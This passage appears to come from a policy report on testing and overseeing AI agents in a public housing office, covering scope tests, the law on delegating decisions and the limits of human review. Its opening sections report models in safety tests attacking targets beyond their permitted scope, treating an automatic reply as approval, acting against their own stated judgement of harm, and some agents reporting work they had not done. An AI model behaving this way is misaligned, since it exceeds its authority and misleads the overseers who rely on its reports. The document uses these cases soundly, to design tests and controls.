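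These figures don't predict how often a housing agent would exceed its authority. The July figures don't even give a reliable rate for the exercise, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI says the models are not sold in the configurations it tested, and that it has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The Singapore–Korea tests are a better guide to office work, although the violations they found were less dramatic.

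A supplier's filters may not help the housing office much, however. The filters AISI disabled detect hacking, but an unauthorised refund looks like an ordinary refund. Only the office knows that an officer should have issued it, so the office has to enforce that limit through its own systems.

Some of the conditions in AISI's tests also have counterparts in ordinary agency work. A housing agent may have wide access because nobody has restricted it. The agent may also be given a claim it can't finish within its instructions, for example when a refund is due today and the only officer who can issue it is on leave. The office should test cases like this, because an agent that behaves well when it can finish a claim within its instructions may behave differently when it can't.

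Writing the limits down helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within them. AISI later reworded its instructions to restrict the exercise to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets that were not on the list. The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An agent could mistake an officer's out-of-office message for approval in the same way. The housing office should specify what counts as approval, such as an officer's confirmation in the payment system, and test what the agent does when it asks for permission and gets no clear answer.

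It is also not enough to ask an agent whether it understands its limits, because it may still exceed them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's report on the simulated tests, found that the model frequently reasoned about the scope of the exercise and still often went beyond it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. A milder example is the agent in the Singapore–Korea refund task, which stated the rule and then broke it.

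The models may have thought that nothing they did was real, which makes these results harder to interpret. AISI calls this the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is the safer approach for an agency, because an agent that mistakes a live case for a test could do real damage.

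Models also differ greatly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the July exercise from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the new runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Those percentages apply only to that point, which Mythos 5 had reached in the original run. But they suggest that an agency should repeat its scope tests whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the new model scores higher on the work itself.

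In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same principle applies to payment systems. It also applies to agencies that run no agents, because someone else's agent may reach their systems, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the housing agent completes 300 test claims without exceeding its authority. A rare violation can easily fail to appear in 300 claims and still occur among the 50,000 that the office may process in a year.

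If the agent's true rate of violations is *p*, its chance of getting through one claim without a violation is 1 − *p*. For 300 independent claims, the chance is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this to 5%, a common threshold:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An agent that exceeds its authority in 1% of claims would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing the test, and would commit 500 violations over 50,000 claims. The true rate for an agent that passes may well be lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. An agent with a rate of 0.5%, or 250 violations in 50,000 claims, would pass more than a fifth of the time.

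A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs:

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible | Violations in 50,000 claims at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The office would need 30,000 runs without a violation to be reasonably confident of no more than five violations a year. A computer could perhaps complete that many, but someone would have to write enough different claims and check the trajectories.

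Repeating the same claims doesn't solve the problem. If the agent always handles a given claim the same way, 30 claims run ten times each are worth little more than 30 runs. The runs must also be independent of one another, which AISI's July runs were not. And they must give the agent an opportunity to break the rule. If only 60 of the 300 claimants are owed a refund, the test can't rule out a violation rate of about 5% among refund cases.

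The office can learn more from the same effort by testing cases in which the agent is more likely to exceed its authority. It could write 300 claims in which a refund is due and the officer is slow to respond. If the agent never issues a refund itself, its violation rate in such cases is plausibly at most about 1%. If these cases make up a tenth of real claims, and the agent never exceeds its authority in the others, the overall rate is at most about 0.1%, or 50 violations in 50,000 claims. That estimate depends on whether the office correctly guessed which cases were likely to lead to violations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

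Restricting the agent's account so that it can only save drafts takes much less work than testing the refund limit thousands of times. The agent then can't issue a refund unless the control itself fails, and the log will record any attempts. The office can use its tests for limits that no setting can enforce, such as which records the agent opens and what it tells claimants. It can also keep checking a random sample of live trajectories for violations too rare for the tests to catch.

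## When may a public body lawfully let an agent decide?

If the housing office authorised its agent to issue refunds, the £120 refund would no longer be a scope violation, but it might still be unlawful. An office can delegate only the powers it holds, and only in ways the law allows. Statutes usually give a power to a named office-holder or body, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a council. If somebody else makes the decision, a court may treat it as invalid even if its facts and figures are correct.

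Gerry Adams, the former leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, won a case on this point. In July 1973 the British government held him without trial under an order signed by a junior minister. He tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. The law let junior ministers sign such orders, but they could be made only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case himself. The question in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) was therefore who had considered the order, not whether the suspicion was justified. The court found the detention unlawful and quashed both convictions.

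### Preparing, making and carrying out

People easily confuse making a decision with signing it. According to the judgment, a junior minister could sign the order, but the Secretary of State, Whitelaw, had to consider it personally and had not done so. UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a ministerial statement about the case, instead attributes the ruling to his failure to sign the order personally.

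An agent can be used to prepare a decision, make it or carry it out. Preparing it means gathering facts, doing calculations and drafting text. Making it means reaching the conclusion that has legal consequences, such as that a claimant is entitled to £600 a month. Carrying it out means updating the record, sending the letter and releasing the money. The law on who may decide mainly concerns making the decision. Officials have long had clerks to fetch files and post letters, so an agent that does only this kind of work raises few new questions about delegation.

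But an agent can go through all three stages in one run. It might read a payslip, choose which of two addresses is the claimant's home, calculate the award, update the record and send the letter. The log would show five steps, none of them labelled as the decision. If an officer approves the letter, she may be making the decision or only signing the letter. The office should settle beforehand which step is the decision, and have the software stop there if the law requires a person to take it.

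### When an official acts for a minister

British ministers do not personally make most of the decisions that statutes assign to them. In 1943 the company Carltona challenged an order requisitioning its factory because a civil servant had made the order on behalf of the Commissioners of Works. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge, and Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under the Carltona principle, a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

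Parliament can exclude the principle by requiring a minister to decide in person. In Adams, Lord Kerr thought that courts should consider the legislation's framework and wording, and how serious the consequences are for the person affected. He called this view provisional because the wording in Adams was clear enough to decide the case. In a text published by UK Parliament, the government calls the court's interpretation erroneous and says that two clauses of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would correct it. The bill was still before Parliament in December 2026, when it passed its second reading in the House of Lords, as reported in The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

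It is uncertain whether the principle covers an agent. The practical argument for it still applies, since no minister could personally decide thousands of claims, and a minister could answer to Parliament for a department's software as well as for its staff. But Lord Greene was describing "responsible officials", and an agent is not an official whom anyone can question or discipline. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, discusses the problem in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers that does not bind the courts. He warns that nobody can assume the principle extends to an automated system. He says the same of statutes that let one person delegate to another, because legislators often did not have automation in mind.

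Parliament can remove the doubt by expressly allowing computers to make decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many of the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. By contrast, the Local Government Act 1972 gives English and Welsh councils a general power to delegate their functions to committees, officers and other councils, but does not mention computers. A government department and a council could therefore run the same agent on similar claims with very different legal backing.

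Sales recommends that a public body first ask whether it has the legal power to use automation to make its decisions. He thinks legal power is less likely to be a problem with a human in the loop, where an official actively decides with the system's help. With a human on the loop, who watches the system but takes no part in individual cases, it may be arguable that the nature of the decision has changed.

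### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether an automated letter was a decision at all. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official keyed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake and waived only a very small part of the interest.

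In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the tax office had already decided in his favour and could not decide again. All three judges thought the natural reading of the office's letter was that his payment would clear the whole debt, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest needed both a conclusion, reached through a mental process, and an outward act expressing it. The official had not reached any conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision to waive it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare.

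The third judge, Justice Kerr, doubted that they would be rare. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must account for technology, because decisions increasingly happen without human thought. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its wording differs from what the official had in mind. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The institute's commentator complained that the debate over whether a decision existed was no practical help in running a modern tax system.

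If a court applied the majority's reasoning to the housing agent, a claimant whom the agent had promised money might be unable to rely on the letter. A claimant whose support it had cut might argue that her old award still stood, but might also struggle to appeal against something that was not legally a decision. The case doesn't settle either point. It concerned a template that an official had misused, not a system meant to decide, and the majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, saw the case as raising the wider question of whether traditional doctrines still work for automated government.

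A statute can avoid the problem. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. Broader reform has been slower. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in 2024. From December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. People will learn from this that a program is involved, but not whether its output is a decision in law.

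### Subordinates and outsiders in the United States

American courts address a similar question in cases on subdelegation, which is when an agency passes on a power that Congress delegated to it. In the leading case, *US Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state commissions decide when telephone companies must share parts of their networks. A federal appeals court held that an agency may normally pass a power to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. To pass a power to an outsider, the agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. One of the court's reasons was that it is harder to tell who is responsible for a decision when an outsider makes it.

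An agent isn't a subordinate officer, but it isn't clearly an outsider either if the agency runs it on its own computers under its own instructions. The argument that an outsider is deciding is stronger if a supplier hosts the agent, writes its instructions and can change the model without asking the agency. The ruling lets outsiders supply facts and advice, as long as the agency makes the final decision itself and doesn't rubber-stamp theirs. An agency that used an agent only to prepare decisions would therefore face less legal risk.

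### Germany's two conditions

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it. The authority must also have neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgement in assessing whether the legal requirements for the act are met. An agent that applied a fixed formula to agreed facts could therefore qualify if a law allowed it, but one that decided whether a claimant's circumstances were exceptional could not, however accurate its decisions were. Section 35a covers only full automation, so it does not stop an agent from drafting a decision that an official then makes.

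As a safeguard for unusual cases, section 24 of the same act requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person provides and the automated procedure would miss. A form with only tick-boxes could make that impossible.

Even within Germany, an evaluator has to check which statute applies. Social benefits, including housing benefit, fall under a separate code. Section 31a of that code allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions, so a German housing office would face a different test from an authority issuing permits.

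### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Data protection law also limits automated decisions, depending on how they affect a person rather than who has the power to make them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises the decision, because someone who can't pay her rent without support is hardly free to refuse consent.

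The word "solely" does not exempt every system that leaves the last step to a person. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a system in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and banks used them to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody might have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

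The ruling concerned a private company, but Article 22 applies to public bodies too. If an AI agent in a housing office recommends awards and officers almost always accept them, its recommendations may count as the decisions. The court did not say how high the acceptance rate must be for this to apply. A high rate may simply mean that the agent is usually right, so the office would also need evidence of how officers reach their conclusions.

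The UK has since moved away from the EU rule. Public Law Project's *Law Commission Consultation Response* (2021) lists the UK version of Article 22 among the limits on automated government decisions, along with privacy and equality law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with a more permissive system. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the date it took effect. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which a housing office may well hold if it pays more to disabled claimants. The UK's data protection regulator has consulted on draft guidance about the new rules.

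The 2025 Act regulates the use of personal data and leaves in place the statutes that give powers to ministers and councils, so an agency could provide every safeguard in the Act and still lack the power to let an agent decide. Mondaq's *AI and public law* (2025) describes the UK as having no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on the subject for England and Wales. New Zealand is also reviewing its law because it has no overarching rules for such decisions, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

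### Discretion, and the rule against giving it up

Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between several lawful outcomes. Under the statute in Pintarich's case, which is typical, the tax commissioner "may" waive interest if, for example, special circumstances make that fair and reasonable. Unlike calculating the interest, which is arithmetic, deciding whether to waive it requires judgement about a particular person.

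British law forbids an authority to fetter its discretion, meaning to give up this choice in advance. An authority may adopt a policy but must remain willing to depart from it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the ministry refused it a grant for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry may follow a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

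If the law gives an office discretion over late claims, an agent that rejects every late application, with no way for a claimant to explain that she was in hospital, would probably break this rule. Sales suggests that courts may find automated systems unsuitable for powers that must be exercised case by case, and that using one without oversight from the person who holds the power may be unlawful. He thinks human involvement may be an especially important safeguard in welfare and social housing. He also sees a benefit in automation, since courts increasingly value consistently applied policies, and software can be more consistent than a large group of officials.

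Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria, which fits older software better than agents built on language models. Such an agent could read the claimant's letter about her hospital stay and make an exception. That would reduce the risk of fettering, but the agent would be exercising a discretion that Parliament gave to someone else. The office could avoid both problems by letting the agent apply the standard rule and send any claim with unusual features to an officer who is free to depart from the rule. This works only if the agent recognises unusual claims, so the office should also have an officer check a sample of those the agent treated as ordinary.

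The officer must also have a real part in the decision. Sales thinks using an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. Courts have applied similar reasoning to officials who rely on human advisers. An official may take advice, but one court found that the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully as a "rubber stamp" for other people's recommendations.

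### Where the discretion goes

Automation can also move discretion without anyone formally delegating it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that this had happened in large agencies that make many formal decisions, such as those on student grants and traffic fines. As computers took over from officials, the important choices passed to the people who designed the systems and turned legislation into code. If a statute refers to a student's "home", a programmer may have to decide whether someone who spends weekends with her parents lives there. That choice applies to every student, although the programmer has no statutory power to interpret the law.

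With a language-model agent, part of this discretion goes to whoever writes its instructions, and part to the supplier that trains the model. But some choices cannot be traced to any person. For example, nobody writes a rule for how the agent should summarise a particular claimant's file, so the agent selects the facts itself. Rystrøm and colleagues call such choices "discretionary micro-decisions" and warn that over time they could shift power from officials to systems that people can neither control nor inspect.

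Suppose a claimant has missed two appointments, and her file contains a doctor's note explaining one of them. The agent could write that she "failed to attend twice" or that she "missed two appointments, one because of illness". Both statements are true, but an officer deciding whether to stop her support may respond differently to each. If the agent leaves out the note, the officer will not have considered all the relevant data, even if she makes the decision herself and thinks about it carefully.

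These choices are hard to control because the agent makes them during preparation, where the law on delegation is most relaxed. Banning them would make the agent useless, since any summary leaves something out. The office could instead test how much they matter by running the agent several times on the same file and giving the summaries to different officers, with enough files and officers to allow for ordinary disagreement. If the outcome often depends on which summary an officer reads, the agent has a substantial influence on the decision. Repeated runs alone could miss certain kinds of evidence that the agent consistently leaves out, such as facts in the claimant's favour, so the office could also check the summaries against the full files.

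### What an evaluator should record

An evaluator needs to examine each type of action separately, because a single agent may do some things that need no special authority and others that the law reserves for a particular person. The table shows a possible record for the housing agent, using an invented statute:

| Action | Stage | Legal source | Office that holds the power | Discretion involved |
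|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up income | Preparing | Housing Act, power to obtain tax records | Director of housing | Little, though the agent chooses which records to search |
| Summarise the file | Preparing | Housing Act, duty to consider each claim | Director of housing | Which facts to include and how to describe them |
| Calculate the award | Making | Regulations, fixed formula | Benefits officer | None once the facts are settled |
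| Waive recovery of an overpayment | Making | Housing Act, the office "may" waive it in cases of hardship | Senior benefits officer | Wide |
| Send the award letter | Carrying out | Regulations, duty to notify the claimant | Benefits officer | None if the wording is standard |

The evaluator should record the exact provision that grants the power and whether it mentions computers. Established practice is not enough, because a practice that was lawful for staff may not be lawful for software. To identify the office that holds the power, the evaluator should trace every step from the person named in the statute to whoever makes the decision now, and read the documents that authorise each step. Asking staff is not a reliable substitute. The official in Pintarich's case could legally waive all of the interest, but believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000.

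To fill in the last column, the evaluator needs the agent's trajectories as well as the statute. An action can look mechanical in the statute and still involve judgement. For example, the agent may have to decide whether an irregular payment from a relative counts as income before it can apply the formula. If the trajectories show the agent making such choices, the evaluator should replace "none" with a description of them and ask the office's lawyers whether the agent may make them. Until the lawyers answer, the agent can prepare the calculation and leave the decision to the benefits officer.

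## Can human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Leaving a decision to a benefits officer may satisfy the law, and agencies usually point to it to assure the public that a person stays in control. The protection it gives claimants depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the officer notices, so the agency needs to test the officer's review as well as the agent.

Human review can take two forms. With a human in the loop, the agent drafts an award letter, which goes out only if an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent issues awards by itself while an officer watches a list of them and stops any that look odd. This officer has to spot problems quickly, because she can't unsend a letter, and a claimant may spend a wrong payment before the office asks for it back.

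An officer who sees only the finished letter may also miss what went wrong earlier. If the agent opened a neighbour's bank details on the way to a correct award, the letter will look fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they run. Testing beforehand can't replace this supervision, because nobody can list every sequence of steps a flexible agent might take.

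### The errors that review leaves behind

Reviewers remove some errors and add others. Suppose the agent gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. Reviewers miss a share *m* of those errors, and wrongly change a share *w* of the outputs that were right. Then:

final error rate = (*e* × *m*) + ((1 − *e*) × *w*)

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs from two agents, using made-up rates for the reviewers, who miss 40% of errors and introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs.

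| | Agent that is right 94% of the time | Agent that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 600 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 240 | 40 |
| Correct outputs they spoil | 188 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 428 | 238 |

The reviewers reduce the first agent's errors but more than double the second agent's, because the second agent gives them so many correct outputs that they can wrongly change. At these rates, reviewing every output reduces errors only if the agent gets more than about 3.2% of them wrong.

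Reviewing 10,000 outputs at three minutes each also takes 500 hours, or about 67 working days of seven and a half hours. With the first agent, review results in 172 fewer errors, so avoiding each one takes nearly three hours. That may be worthwhile if an error leaves a family unable to pay the rent, but not if it puts the wrong date on a reminder. The model treats all errors as equally serious, so an office should calculate the result separately for each kind.

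The model also assumes that reviewers correct every error they find and that their miss rate stays the same as the agent improves. The miss rate could instead rise, because an officer who has not seen a mistake for a month may stop looking for one.

### Following the machine, or one's own opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, for example by accepting a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the software is known to be more accurate. Automation bias leads reviewers to miss a larger share of errors, while algorithm aversion leads them to wrongly override a larger share of correct outputs.

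People don't always defer to a computer. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Neither experiment found automation bias, meaning a greater tendency to follow the algorithm than the expert.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. If housing officers behaved the same way, they might catch most of the agent's wrong refusals overall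 but miss more of them when the claimant came from a group they distrusted, which an average detection rate would not show.

Professional judgement can have a similar effect. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well correct an AI system's error about something they understand, but they are much less likely to correct an error that matches their own mistaken intuition.

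Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to care about questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. In studies where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

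Trained caseworkers therefore probably do better than online workers, but how much better depends on the office. According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and having to answer to other people reduces it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments require human oversight without asking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask.

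His second objection is that the requirement can make things worse. An agency that would hesitate to let faulty software decide on its own may adopt it if an official has to approve the results. If the official can't detect the faults, the public is left with faulty software and a false sense of security.

Other evidence, some of which Green cites, suggests that reviewers can catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that child-welfare staff overrode many of the erroneous risk scores that their software sometimes showed them. So human review can work, at least for experienced staff who have other information about the case. This is compatible with Green's argument, because he wants agencies to show that review works in their own setting. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would test human review experimentally before adopting an algorithm, and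 then track how often officials overrule it.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

Most of this research concerns software that gives a person one score or recommendation. Much less is known about how well people check an agent that may take dozens of steps and hand over finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

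In a controlled study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automated checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Every participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their gaze, heart activity and use of the keyboard and mouse.

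Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they paid little attention to what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. If reviewers respond this way, their miss rate could rise as an agent improves.

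A housing officer would face the same difficulty with an out-of-date income figure. The letter would be complete, the arithmetic would be correct, and no warning would appear, so she could catch the error only by opening the income record herself. If the office's software already rejects awards that exceed the rent, she adds nothing by checking for them again. Her review is useful mainly for errors that no automatic check detects.

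Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two. On the hardest task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

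The participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tested shorter displays with another 12 people, who judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a display of what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, again with 12 people, the researchers built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Compared with the old interface, participants found errors considerably faster (0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were much more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

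Studies of 12 people give very rough estimates, and buying pizza is very different from assessing a housing claim. Still, the office should be wary of a supplier who advertises a review screen that officers like and can get through quickly, because only accuracy would protect a claimant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured speed, confidence and accuracy separately.

### Offices designed for occasional approval

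Even a good reviewer needs an organisation that gives her time, information and the power to stop the agent. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency, about how their organisations oversee digital projects.

In these agencies, separate units or individuals handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and many can veto a project. Project teams consult them when something changes, such as when a project starts using a new kind of data. After approval, oversight generally stops until the next change. Officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some said they narrowed a project's scope before these units saw it.

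Approval at a few fixed points suits software that behaves the same way every month. An agent makes new choices on every claim, and the housing office can't call in its data protection officer each time. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want continuous oversight, mostly by the departments that use the agent, since a caseworker is more likely than a central compliance team to recognise an implausible payslip. They would keep some central coordination, partly because working with an agent may influence the judgement of the staff who oversee it.

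They identify five areas an agency has to organise: who is responsible when an agent works across departments, how staff can see what it is doing, evaluation before launch, security, and independent audits. Only one of the six officials mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority in their organisation.

The paper also recommends different tools for technical teams and caseworkers, so the housing officer should see the claim and its evidence rather than a log of software calls. Non-technical staff should help design the screens they will use. The tools must also work with old systems and paper files, where the software can't observe every step.

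The main obstacle is workload. Officials said that staff outside the digital units were already very busy and saw tasks such as supervising imperfect software as a burden. Moving oversight to those staff without giving them more time could produce the hurried approvals that Green worries about. The study covered only six officials, all of whom had taken a course that the lead researcher coordinated, and it did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

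### The dispute among American officials

Some US officials doubt that agencies can keep a person in the loop for every use of AI. Ankur Saini is the chief product and technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation, including the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. That agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that many fraudulent carriers go undetected. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Saini says that for AI used in work like this, there is no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", because the person will always be the limiting factor.

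Saini's argument has some force. If an agent took one action per inspection and each action needed a three-minute check, review would take 25,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 15 full-time staff. Delay also puts people at risk, because a dangerous lorry that nobody inspects stays on the road. Saini would start with low-risk steps, such as asking a carrier for documents, and he accepts that the government must be able to explain its decisions.

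Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). He wants agents to do the work and report back. His conditions are minimal privileges, a sound risk management framework, and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. But some agents in the Singapore–Korea tests reported work they had not done, so Rojas's monitoring would have to rely on records that the agent does not write.

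Others insist on keeping people involved. Melody Bell, who runs an environmental management centre at the Department of Energy, said it would "never take the human being out of the equation". Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favours humans in the loop because of the security threat from AI, and compared the agency's responsibility to that of someone who gives a child a gun. Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said agencies would never replace humans because the work is too complex. Her point is mainly about jobs, though, and an agency could keep all its staff and still let an agent send letters that nobody had read.

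The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans, since Saini wants to hand over only "benign decisions" and Rojas wants tight limits. But a shortage of reviewers does not make an agent safer, and the officials who insist on human review offered no figures on how many errors it catches.

An office can review only some of the outputs, but the benefit depends heavily on which ones it chooses. Suppose the agent makes 600 errors in 10,000 outputs and the reviewers are the same as before. If they check a random tenth of the outputs, they catch about 36 errors in 50 hours. If the office can identify a riskier tenth that contains half of the errors, they catch 180 in the same time. After subtracting the correct outputs that the reviewers spoil, the office has 166 fewer errors, almost matching the reduction of 172 from spending 500 hours checking everything.

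This works only if the office can identify the risky cases. It might choose claims with irregular income, large changes in the award, or conflicting documents. It would still need to check a small random sample of the rest for errors that reviewers would otherwise miss. Where the law requires an official to make the decision, or an error could cause someone to lose their home, the office should keep a person involved in every case and pay for the time.

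### How to test the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the cases that officers review. The office takes past claims that experienced caseworkers have settled, adds errors to a few of them, and mixes them all into the normal queue. Officers should know that the office does this but not which claims it has altered. The software must block every planted case from taking effect, even if an officer approves it.

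The planted errors should resemble the ones the agent makes, and most should trigger no warning. For example, the office could plant cases that use last year's rent limit, leave a doctor's note out of a summary, or attribute one claimant's wages to another. It should also include cases where the agent acted outside its authority but the award was correct. If officers miss nearly all of these, the review screen may not show them what they need to spot the errors, and asking them to try harder won't help.

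The office can test for selective adherence by planting the same error in matched claims that differ only in details such as the claimant's name or nationality. It should plant both underpayments and overpayments, because an officer who catches overpayments far more often than underpayments is protecting the budget better than they are protecting claimants.

The office should record four things:

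- the share of planted errors that officers detect, and the share they then correct properly
- the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change
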